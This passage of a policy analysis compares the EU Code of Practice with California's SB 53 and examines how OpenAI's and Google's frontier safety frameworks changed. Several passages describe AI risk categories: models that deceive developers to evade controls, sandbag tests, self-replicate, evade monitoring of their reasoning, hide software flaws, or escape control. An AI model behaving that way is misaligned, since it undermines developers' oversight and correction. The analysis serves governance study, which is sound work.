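| Framework | Full text to the AI Office; a public summary if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | Full text on the company's website, with limited redactions |
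| Report on each model | Detailed Model Report to the AI Office; a public summary under the same condition | Public report at release, with summaries of risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Risks | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and others the company identifies | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting without human oversight, and evasion of control |
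| Size of harm | No fixed number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, then updates and a final report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Internal use | Part of risk management, but the Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market | The framework must cover it; summaries of risk assessments go to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
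| Whistleblowers | Non-retaliation is an example of a healthy risk culture | A ban on retaliation, an anonymous internal channel and a right to sue |
| Penalties | None of its own; the Commission can fine companies under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation, in a case brought by the Attorney General |

California's SB 53 has a compute threshold ten times higher than the Code's, and most of its duties depend on a company's revenue, so a smaller signatory can be covered by the Code but exempt from most of SB 53. Changes in such a company's safety practices are easier to attribute to the Code.

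The Code's and SB 53's lists of risks differ most on manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out. They also differ on cyberattacks, which SB 53 counts only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, whereas the Code also covers models that help human hackers. The difference on cyberattacks helps little in isolating the Code's effect, since most large developers tracked cyber risks before either text existed.

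SB 53 is a better explanation for new publications than for stricter testing. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. They must explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. For example, a large developer must describe its approach to using third parties, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside testing. The Code, by contrast, makes outside testing the default.

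California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. An ambitious promise can therefore create legal liability, which gives a company a reason to keep its California framework modest and put other commitments in other documents. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a compliance document separate from their own safety policy.

The two texts can also reinforce each other. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. A company could treat the Code as one of these and carry its contents into its California framework. The resulting change would be hard to attribute to either text alone.

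For incident reporting, the definitions matter more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, theft of model weights or loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Under the Code, signatories must report theft of weights within five days even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 is broader in one respect. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Code's list of reportable harms has no equivalent, although such an event might count as a near miss. A company cannot comply with SB 53 by sending California its European report, because the law allows only designated federal rules to substitute for its own.

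California's law protects whistleblowers much more strongly than the Code does. It bans retaliation against employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must also give employees who report anonymously monthly updates on the investigation. A reporting channel introduced around January 2026 is therefore probably due more to California's law than to the Code, and some companies already had such channels. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded anonymous channels in Anthropic's policy of May 2025, before either text was final.

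### METR's model framework, before and after SB 53

METR wrote a safety framework for an imaginary developer, which real companies can copy and adapt. The version of 13 August 2025 draws mainly on the Code and also on METR's survey of company policies. METR revised it on 18 November, adding California's SB 53 to its sources, and marked which passages came from the Code or the AI Act, which from SB 53 and which from neither. Comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of what a company with a framework already written for the EU had to add for California.

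| Part of the framework | August 2025 | November 2025 | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risks beyond the Code's four | Potential scale of harm, the model's capabilities and similar criteria | Also whether the conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | SB 53 |
| Internal use | No separate report | A heading for internal-use risk reports | SB 53 |
| Public summaries | "As necessary" | The overview drops this condition | Possibly SB 53 |
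| Record of changes | No separate heading | A changelog | Either: the Code requires a changelog, and SB 53 a published reason for material changes |
| Cyber offence | One tier, for tasks that take an expert 8 hours | A second tier, at 40 hours | METR's judgement |
| Automated AI research | Tier at 8 hours | Tier at 40 hours | METR's judgement |
| Sabotage by a model | A description of harmful outcomes | Also measurable signs, such as 80% reliability on software tasks longer than 8 hours | The Code's demand for measurable tiers, or METR's judgement |

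The hours in the cyber and AI research tiers refer to how long a task takes a human expert. A model reaches a tier if it can complete such tasks with a 50% success rate. In both versions, a model also reaches the AI research tier if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows in its November version that SB 53 required few additions to a framework based on the Code. Where the two overlap, METR sometimes only added a footnote, such as one noting that California also requires developers to define thresholds. A company's decision to have risk tiers could therefore be a response to the Code, to SB 53, or to neither.

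No law required the changes that would matter most in practice. Between August and November, METR raised the AI research tier from 8 hours to 40. The earlier version called for developers to have RAND's security level 3 or higher, which is meant to stop most malicious attackers, and the later one called for level 4 or higher. METR tells developers that the Code does not prescribe its tiers and that they can choose others. If a company had made the same revision that autumn, an outsider comparing the two versions could easily have credited it to European or California rules.

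METR left the harmful manipulation tier blank in both versions of its template. It quoted the Code's definition, noted that developers should define a measurable tier, and listed protections such as not training a model to secretly influence users' opinions. In November it added monitoring for large-scale political propaganda, but still set no threshold. A company that wrote its own manipulation threshold therefore did not copy it from METR, and SB 53 gave the company no reason to write one.

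The example is biased because METR started from the Code. It shows how little California's law adds to a framework written for the Code, but gives no direct evidence about a company that wrote its framework for California alone. METR considers the November template neither state of the art nor what it would recommend "absent regulatory requirements".

### Seoul, the testing institutes and New York

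The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in Seoul in 2024, explain many of the first safety policies better than the Code does. The policies were due before the Paris summit of February 2025 and had to set thresholds for intolerable risks. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Code's rule on acceptable risk closely resembles this promise. A company that published its first framework after July 2025 may simply have been meeting its Seoul commitment late.

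Testing by the British and American government institutes also predates the Code. The UK AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, but Anthropic had given it similar access in 2024. A mention of a government institute in a model's documentation is therefore weak evidence of the Code's effect. It would be stronger evidence if a company published criteria for selecting outside evaluators, or gave them free access after release to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, because the Code specifically requires both.

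New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it may explain preparations in late 2026 but is unlikely to have caused changes made in the summer of 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* treats comparing that law with the RAISE Act as critical for anticipating where American policy on frontier models may go. The RAISE Act could therefore influence companies beyond its own requirements, because a company that expects more such laws has a reason to build one set of procedures that fits them all, including the Code.

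### What the outside ratings can show

The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index that compares companies on a set of indicators. For the risk-management indicators of November 2025, it made tables that set the Code's measures beside the documents of eight companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It found no public safety framework from the three Chinese companies. The tables describe what each document contains but don't grade it.

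| Company and document | Date in 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Numerical thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April | Not among the tracked risks | One partly quantitative, for AI research |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 14 May | Considered but left out | One, for AI research |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | 14 July | Not included | None recorded |
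| xAI, Risk Management Framework | 20 August | Not a separate risk | For biological and chemical risks, and for dishonesty |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 22 September | Included, with an exploratory threshold | None recorded |

The dates limit what we can conclude from this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents predate the final Code, and Meta, which refused to sign, published its version four days after the Code came out. xAI and Google are the only signatories whose documents came out late enough to give them reasonable time to respond. But the institute took several governance entries in Google's column from version 2.0 of Google's policy, so those entries cannot show whether version 3.0 changed anything.

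Google's entry on manipulation is the most promising evidence in the tables that the Code had an effect. Google's policy did not cover this risk in March 2025, and SB 53 does not cover it either. Google added it a week before the governor approved SB 53. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the policy, Google said it chose which risks to include based on early research into which ones were most likely to lead to severe harm. Google may therefore have added manipulation as part of its own plans, though the Code could also have been a motive. So far, the addition is also only a change to the written policy.

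The tables give less support to the idea that the Code had made risk tiers measurable by November. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta described almost all their thresholds in words. xAI instead set a limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biological and chemical questions, but its draft had relied on benchmarks before the Code existed.

Some governance practices that match the Code predate it. Anthropic and OpenAI already had board-level oversight of safety decisions in their spring 2025 policies. The institute found that audits at these two companies mainly concerned security controls, and it found no mention of audits in Meta's or xAI's frameworks. A rater who asked only whether a company had "audits" could therefore give credit for something narrower than the Code's assurance role, which covers all of risk management.

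A rise in a company's overall score would be even harder to interpret. The index's previous edition came out in July 2025, the month the Commission published the Code, and the next comparison followed only four months later, long before enforcement began. A grade combines many practices and can rise because a company released a more thorough system card or answered more of the raters' questions. When companies are measured against the Code, they can also look better by adopting its vocabulary. SaferAI, which Campos founded, also rates companies' risk management largely from what they publish, so its ratings have the same weakness.

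The scores would suggest that the Code had an effect only if signatories' scores rose more than those of comparable non-signatories, on the same criteria and on points that SB 53 does not cover. Meta and the three Chinese companies are a poor comparison group because they also differ from the signatories in how openly they release their models and which governments they answer to.

### What outsiders cannot see

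The AI Office receives the full Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports. When the Code requires a public summary of a Model Report, the summary need only describe the risk assessment results and the protections at a high level. A company could therefore have started estimating the probability of each risk, or given the AI Office new test results, without outsiders knowing.

Signatories also meet in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission says the taskforce is meant to help ensure the Code is applied coherently. If companies accept an interpretation of the Code there, it could change how they test a model long before it changes a published policy.

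This secrecy makes it hardest for outsiders to observe how companies carry out the duties with the least precedent: reporting to a regulator and meeting fixed incident deadlines. Published evidence therefore probably understates the Code's effect in these areas. It may overstate the effect on safety policies, because companies can give old practices new names.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their frameworks in full and explain any material change within 30 days. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without compromising those secrets or security. They also face penalties for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Much of what outsiders can learn about how signatories manage risk therefore comes from disclosures California requires,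 which need not cover manipulation.

California exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, must produce annual reports from 1 January 2027, but these will contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. The AI Office is better placed to trace the Code's effect, because it can compare a signatory's successive unredacted reports with each other and with those of other companies.

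## OpenAI

On 11 July 2025, the day after the Commission published the Code, OpenAI announced it would sign. In an update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), a page on its website, the company said signing "reinforces" many safety and transparency measures it had pioneered. Its examples were the Preparedness Framework (its frontier safety policy since 2023), the system cards it publishes with major models, a public page of safety test results, a network of outside experts who probe its models for weaknesses, and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI, which had taken part in the drafting, also said these measures had informed the Code.

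If that is right, OpenAI had little to change. One partial check is to compare the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework with the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to meet its new legal duties.

### Two frameworks side by side

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) focuses on three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement (a model speeding up AI research, including work on its own successors). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for Critical, so the framework requires it to halt further development of any model at that level until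 it has specified them.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, which the board's Safety and Security Committee can review and the board can reverse.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the safety framework that California's SB 53 obliges the company to publish and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the EU Code requires. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document on 28 May, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" and said the new document applied relevant parts of it to specific regulatory obligations. The Preparedness Framework remains in force and also covers practices that go beyond legal requirements.

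The publication date does little to show whether the EU rules or SB 53 prompted the document. OpenAI published it more than ten months after announcing it would sign the Code, almost five months after SB 53 took effect, and about two months before the Commission could start enforcing the AI Act's duties. The AI Office may have received the full version much earlier, since a signatory must approve its Framework at least two weeks before it releases a model with systemic risk.

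The contents are more informative. The table sorts them by where they most likely came from.

| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Four risk categories | Three tracked categories and five for research | The Code |
| Harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | SB 53 |
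| Cyber tiers 2 and 3 | High and Critical | Carried over |
| CBRN tiers 2 and 3 | High and Critical for biology and chemistry | Carried over |
| Three loss-of-control tiers | Two thresholds for self-improvement; related abilities under research | Shared |
| Harmful manipulation, with no tiers | Persuasion removed | The Code |
| Estimates of probability and severity | An assessment of remaining risk | The Code |
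| Decision on Model Report updates every six months | None | The Code |
| Oversight by OpenAI Ireland's board | Oversight by a committee of OpenAI's board | The Code |
| Yearly assessment | Yearly review | Carried over, now also a legal duty |
| Remediation plan for non-adherence | Corrective action after substantiated reports | The Code, with a precedent |
| Public changelog within 30 days of a material update | A changelog, with no deadline | Shared |
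| Incident reports to authorities | None | Shared |
| Security measures | Similar measures for High models | Carried over, under the Code's headings |

### Old thresholds under new names

The upper two cyber tiers are the old High and Critical thresholds with small changes. In both documents, a model reaches the middle tier if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches the top tier if it can develop, without human help, working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. In 2026 OpenAI added examples and a reference to the advantage small organisations would gain.

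The biological and chemical thresholds are also the same. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches Tier 3 if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention.

The heading for these tiers covers all four parts of CBRN, as the Code does, but Tiers 2 and 3 are about biology and chemistry. In April 2025 OpenAI had moved nuclear and radiological risks to its research list, reasoning that the essential knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to obtain. It repeats this reasoning in the 2026 document and says it will keep developing threat models. The Code's wording therefore brought nuclear weapons back under a main heading, but OpenAI still has no nuclear threshold.

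Tier 1 is new and covers models that offer roughly what public sources do, or limited help with known methods. It probably doesn't affect any decision. OpenAI had dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025 because they played no part in how it ran the policy, and neither the Code nor SB 53 specifically calls for a bottom tier.

OpenAI lowered its figures for severe harm. Its 2025 policy addressed harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the 2026 document includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The new figures come from California's SB 53, but OpenAI left out serious injuries, which the law counts together with deaths. An attack that killed 40 people and seriously injured 200 would therefore meet the law's test but fall below OpenAI's figure for deaths, though the company's wider phrase "severe harm" could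 still cover it. OpenAI did not lower its cyber or biological thresholds in response.

The Code's demand for measurable tiers also did not lead OpenAI to publish numbers. OpenAI describes the cyber tiers as measurable and says the CBRN tiers quantify capabilities, but it defines both in words. It uses automated tests, with threshold scores fixed in advance, to indicate when a model may have reached a new tier. OpenAI already had such scores in 2025, under the name "indicative thresholds", but neither document gives them. The AI Office may have received them.

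In some respects the public summary contains less than the older policy. The Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards each threshold triggers and the conditions under which development must stop. The Frontier Governance Framework has a general rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable, but it does not link specific safeguards to each tier or forecast when OpenAI expects a model to pass the highest tier reached so far. The Code requires both the links and the forecast in the full Framework but gives companies some discretion over what they publish, so their absence from the summary does not show that OpenAI left them out of the full version.

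The summary also omits a provision of the Preparedness Framework that critics of voluntary policies might have expected the Code to remove. The provision says OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and find that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI has not said that it gave up this option. If OpenAI used the option, it would still have to show the AI Office that the model's risks were acceptable under the Code, which has no exception for a competitor's conduct.

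On security, OpenAI adopted the Code's structure more than its substance. Four headings, including one on "hardening" access to unreleased model parameters, closely follow an appendix to the Code. The measures under them, such as encryption, multi-factor authentication, restricted access and outside audits, were mostly already in the 2025 policy. Staff screening and the default restriction on outgoing network connections from models' test environments are more explicit than before. The summary does not specify which attackers OpenAI aims to withstand, although the Code requires the company to define this.

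### New tiers for loss of control

OpenAI changed its thresholds for loss of control more than its other thresholds. In April 2025 it had two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model would reach High if its effect, compared with a 2024 baseline, equalled giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It would reach Critical if it could fully automate AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed.

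OpenAI kept four related dangers on a research list: acting autonomously for long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests (sandbagging), surviving and copying itself without human help, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI planned responses to these dangers but set no graded thresholds for them. For example, if it could not overcome a model's sandbagging, it would assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true score.

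The 2026 tiers combine these abilities:

- A Tier 1 model completes complex tasks at below expert level and deceives only in narrow situations when strongly prompted.
- A Tier 2 model roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. It might hide a flaw in software that survives expert review.
- A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping control.

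OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. They are also harder to measure than what they replaced in this document, because they omit the fivefold speed-up. Whether a model is "superior to the most expert humans" in "most complex projects" is largely a matter of judgement.

The Code and California's SB 53 could each explain the change. The Code requires tiers for loss of control, and SB 53 covers models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI's reference to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it also comes from SB 53. The company's own research might eventually have led to similar tiers, since it said in April 2025 that it might move research categories into its tracked categories. But in July 2026 it still described its Preparedness Framework as last updated in 2025. It had added the broader tiers to its legal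 document without announcing a matching revision of its own policy, so legal duty is the more likely reason they appeared in May.

### How manipulation left and returned

Harmful manipulation is the clearest case of wording that OpenAI adopted because of the Code. OpenAI's original policy of December 2023 included persuasion, and its February 2025 update on voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit still listed persuasion among the risks that the policy identified and evaluated (OpenAI, 2025). Two months later, OpenAI removed the category and did not put it on the new research list.

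OpenAI said in the policy that persuasion did not meet its criteria for tracked risks, and pointed to its definition of severe harm. To be tracked, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also believed many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and cited its work on labelling AI-generated content. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

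The decision was consistent with that definition. A campaign that swings an election may do enormous damage without killing thousands of people, and that damage is hard to measure in dollars. The definition had therefore settled much of the question in advance. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal at the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected instead that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). But he welcomed the update overall and noted that nobody had strictly required it.

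The Code did not let OpenAI apply its own definition, because harmful manipulation is one of the Code's specified risks. The 2026 document includes that category, which SB 53 doesn't cover. OpenAI's earlier plans are a poor explanation for its inclusion, since the company had removed the subject from its Preparedness Framework only three months before the Code came out and has not announced its return.

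OpenAI's definition is narrower than the Code's. The Code covers the distortion of behaviour or beliefs, directed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, particularly through long conversations in which people don't notice the influence. OpenAI mentions behaviour but not beliefs, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A chatbot that gradually misleads a minister over several weeks clearly falls under the Code's definition but is a borderline case under OpenAI's.

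The summary has no tiers for manipulation, although OpenAI writes under that heading that "this risk tier is subject to further research". OpenAI says it estimates probability and severity for the other three risks but is still at an early stage in working out how to assess manipulation. It considers many manipulation risks "best addressed" by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing models beforehand.

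This argument has some merit, because an influence operation depends on fake accounts, money and an audience as well as persuasive text, and a laboratory test of one model would miss most of that. Monitoring can find real operations, and OpenAI was already investigating them before the Code existed. But monitoring starts after a model is released, so it cannot inform the decision to release it. Pre-release tests can also be broader than a questionnaire. The Code lists simulations and studies with human participants as possible methods, and OpenAI itself evaluated persuasion risks until early 2025.

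The text of the Code also counts against OpenAI here. The European Commission's version of the safety chapter lets a company use other acceptance criteria when tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four specified risks. Manipulation is one of those four, so a signatory needs measurable tiers and a full assessment before release, as well as monitoring. The unredacted Framework seems unlikely to contain tiers that the summary omits, because OpenAI describes its whole approach as exploratory and does not claim to estimate the risk.

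The Code therefore put manipulation back on OpenAI's list a little over a year after the company had removed it. OpenAI's description of how it handles the risk has changed little since April 2025.

### Model Reports, the Irish board and the yearly assessment

The Code had more influence on the procedural parts of the 2026 document. Before July 2025, OpenAI wrote a Capabilities Report on what a model could do and a Safeguards Report on its protections, both for its own Safety Advisory Group. It published selected findings in system cards. It now also documents its assessment in a Model Report, which it calls by the Code's full name, "Safety and Security Model Report". OpenAI says it records why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. This wording is very close to the Code's.

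OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models. This is slightly weaker than the Code, which requires an update at least every six months unless an exception applies. OpenAI lists the same three exceptions but changes the first, which in the Code applies if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI's version applies if the capabilities have not *materially* changed.

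If OpenAI gave an existing model access to customers' email accounts and payment systems four months after release, the model could do more harm even though its underlying abilities were the same. The Code would require an updated report at six months, but OpenAI's wording of the exception would not. In the same document, OpenAI also promises an update if new integrations materially increase risk, which would probably cover this case. For smaller changes, the two texts could lead to different results.

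The Code may also address part of Adler's complaint. OpenAI's 2025 policy ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a fine-tuned version of a model below the High threshold unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. Under the 2026 document, further training that materially changes a model's capabilities can trigger a new risk assessment and an updated Model Report, though OpenAI still decides what counts as material.

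The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited handles oversight for EU purposes, as this subsidiary provides the models in the EU and is responsible for compliance with the Code. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 did not give the Irish company a role. There is no reason to involve it under SB 53, and OpenAI names a different company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, for California.

The Irish directors' powers are less clear. They receive material updates to the framework "for oversight", as does the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The summary does not explicitly give the directors power to stop a release. For more detail on deployment decisions, OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive makes final decisions and the parent's board can reverse them. A subsidiary's directors have legal duties of their own and could refuse to put a model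 on the EU market, but it is uncertain whether they would do so against the wishes of the company that develops it.

The summary also only partly covers the other responsibilities that the Code recommends assigning. It mentions compliance reviews and lists executives who can propose changes to the framework, including the chief compliance officer and the head of preparedness. It does not identify who owns each risk or who independently assures the board that the whole system works. The outside audits it describes concern information security.

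OpenAI had already promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, so the yearly assessment is mostly a continuation. The Code added a check on whether the company had followed its own rules. Specifically "for the EU Code of Practice", OpenAI promises to draw up and carry out a remediation plan if it finds an instance of non-adherence. Before, the process depended on someone reporting a possible violation, which OpenAI would then investigate and, if substantiated, correct. Checking for violations every year is more demanding, at least on paper.

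OpenAI counts the 12 months for its first assessment from the "Effective Dates" of the California law and the Code, but does not state those dates. If the Code's date is 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's duties began to apply, the assessment was due by early August 2026. OpenAI's public account of 31 July does not mention an assessment.

The company has an internal response plan that covers how staff detect, investigate and report incidents. The summary uses California's term, "critical safety incidents", and commits the company to reporting them to the authorities "within the required deadlines". It does not state the Code's deadlines of two to 15 days. The 2025 policy had nothing on reporting incidents to a regulator, so this commitment is new, but both the Code and California's rules required it.

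### Outside testing: "may" and "will"

OpenAI's summary differs most from the Code on independent testing. The company writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which "may include" independent evaluators. The Code commits signatories to ensuring that qualified independent external evaluators test the model, with two exceptions.

The new wording is even looser than OpenAI's own policy of April 2025. Under that policy, if OpenAI decided that a release warranted deeper investigation, it *would* work with third parties "when available and feasible" to test the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI made a similar promise about testing safeguards. Both promises left the first decision to OpenAI, but once it had decided in favour, the policy created an expectation that outsiders would be involved.

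SB 53 may explain the weaker wording. The same document is OpenAI's framework under that California law, so a promise in it to use outside evaluators for every major model would be enforceable in California. Saying only that OpenAI "may" use them avoids that liability without changing its duty under the Code, which it accepted by signing. On this reading, the summary is a poor guide to what OpenAI does in Europe, even though it is meant to tell the public how the company complies.

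OpenAI used outside testers before the Code. The British and American government institutes had tested its o1 model in late 2024, and the company already had its Red Teaming Network. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, published on 31 July 2026, OpenAI says it has brought outside experts into testing "for years" and mentions work with the two institutes and with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

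None of this shows that the Code led to more outside testing or made that testing more independent. The July account does not identify an evaluator that OpenAI engaged because of the Code, or a model that it tested differently. Under the Code, experts in the Red Teaming Network count as independent only if they do not depend on OpenAI financially or operationally, and the company does not describe its arrangements with them. Working with a government institute on testing methods is also different from having it evaluate a particular model for all four specified risks.

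OpenAI publishes details of its assessments in system cards at launch, so these are the natural place to look for a change. OpenAI already had outside testers in 2024, so a 2026 card that only mentions one would not be evidence of the Code's effect. The card would need to show something the Code specifically requires, such as independent tests for each of the four risks, including manipulation, or an explanation of why no qualified tester was available. Published criteria for choosing evaluators who receive access after release would also be evidence, but the Frontier Governance Framework contains none.

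### What changed in practice

In its July 2026 account, OpenAI promises to explain how it has "strengthened" its approach in line with the EU framework. But most of its safety examples predate the Code: testing before release, system cards, outside experts, the Model Spec and the Preparedness Framework. The main new one is the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI also describes new labels and watermarks for AI-generated content, but these fall under a separate EU code on transparency.

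The account's one example of safeguards adapting to stronger models is Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme through which OpenAI gives legitimate defenders access to advanced cyber abilities while trying to prevent misuse. Since May 2026 OpenAI has also worked with European cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to equip them with its most advanced cyber models. Limiting access to vetted users is one of the safety measures suggested in the Code, but it was also in OpenAI's April 2025 policy, as "trust-based access". The company links its European cyber work to a Commission action plan on cybersecurity rather than to the Code.

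Other changes with a clear European origin are useful to customers and rights holders but have little to do with severe risks. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page links to the summaries of its models' training content that Article 53 of the Act requires. It also offers a form for requesting model documentation and for complaints under the Code's Copyright chapter.

Risk estimation is the part of OpenAI's safety work most likely to have changed. OpenAI says it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. Its 2025 policy required an assessment of the risk remaining after safeguards, but not separate estimates of probability and severity. The Code requires both estimates, unlike SB 53. OpenAI has not published any of these estimates in the framework. If it started making them after July 2025, its safety work has changed, but it may have made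 them privately for years.

OpenAI now also uses the Code's term "safety margins". As an example, it says that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. But it had taken this approach to biological risk with ChatGPT Agent in the summer of 2025, when the final Code was only days or weeks old, so the Code's rule about margins gave a name to a precaution OpenAI was already taking.

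Critics can therefore fairly say that the Frontier Governance Framework mainly restates existing practice, and OpenAI's own description of it suggests the same. This is true of the cyber and biological thresholds, most security measures and the way the company decides on releases. It is less true of Model Reports, the Irish board's role and the yearly check on adherence, which created work and responsibilities that the 2025 policy did not. Those changes could matter if an official or director used them to challenge a release, but OpenAI's public accounts do not describe any such challenge, or any launch that the company delayed, restricted or cancelled because of the Code.

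The most prominent public dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its safety policy concerned California's SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of violating the law when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI had not kept its safety commitments, which the law had made binding. The claim does not establish a violation, but it shows that outsiders can use a developer's published commitments to challenge its conduct.

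The Preparedness Framework requires High cyber models to have protections against misuse before external release and, for large-scale internal use, protections against a model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. Three months after that complaint, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its framework under California law. The new document does not attach specific safeguards to its cyber tiers. A watchdog that relied on it alone would find it harder to argue that a particular safeguard was missing, though there is no evidence that OpenAI wrote it with the complaint in mind.

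## Google

Google revised its existing policy, whereas OpenAI wrote a separate document for regulators. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published the first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, followed by version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The Code came out between versions 2.0 and 3.0, so comparing those two shows fairly clearly what Google promised before and after it. Google does not mention the Code in any version, so the links drawn here are inferences from wording and timing.

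### What Google said when it signed

Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the Code. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Meta was at that point the only large American technology company to have refused. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final text was closer to Europe's economic goals than earlier versions. He remained concerned that the AI Act and the Code would slow the development and use of AI in Europe by departing from EU copyright law, delaying approvals, and requiring companies to expose trade secrets.

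The second and third reasons could apply to the safety chapter. A company may have to delay a release until it finishes the required Framework and Model Report, and the report shows officials the company's test results and development plans.

Walker promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code proportionate. He did not name any safety practice that Google would change, and he did not claim, as OpenAI had, that the Code reinforced what the company was already doing.

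### Critical and tracked capability levels

Google built its framework around critical capability levels. To define one, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. It runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to each level, and sets an alert threshold slightly below the level so that a model is unlikely to pass it between tests. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, Google reviews a safety case, which is an argument that its protections have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

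Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added tracked capability levels for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". A model that reaches one needs protections proportionate to the lower risk and an assessment of the remaining risk, but not a safety case.

| Risk | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
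| CBRN | One critical level | One critical level | One critical and one tracked level |
| Cyber offence | Two critical levels | One critical level | One critical level |
| Harmful manipulation | None | One exploratory critical level | One exploratory critical level |
| Automated AI research | Two critical levels | Two critical levels | Two critical levels |
| Loss of control | Two critical levels | Two levels, for illustration only | One tracked level |

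Google said it introduced the tracked levels to spot less extreme risks sooner. The AI Act may have been another reason. It defines systemic risk by "significant impact", a lower bar than severe harm, so a policy that covered only severe harm could have missed some systemic risks. Google also used the word "significant", but that is only weak evidence that the Act influenced the policy.

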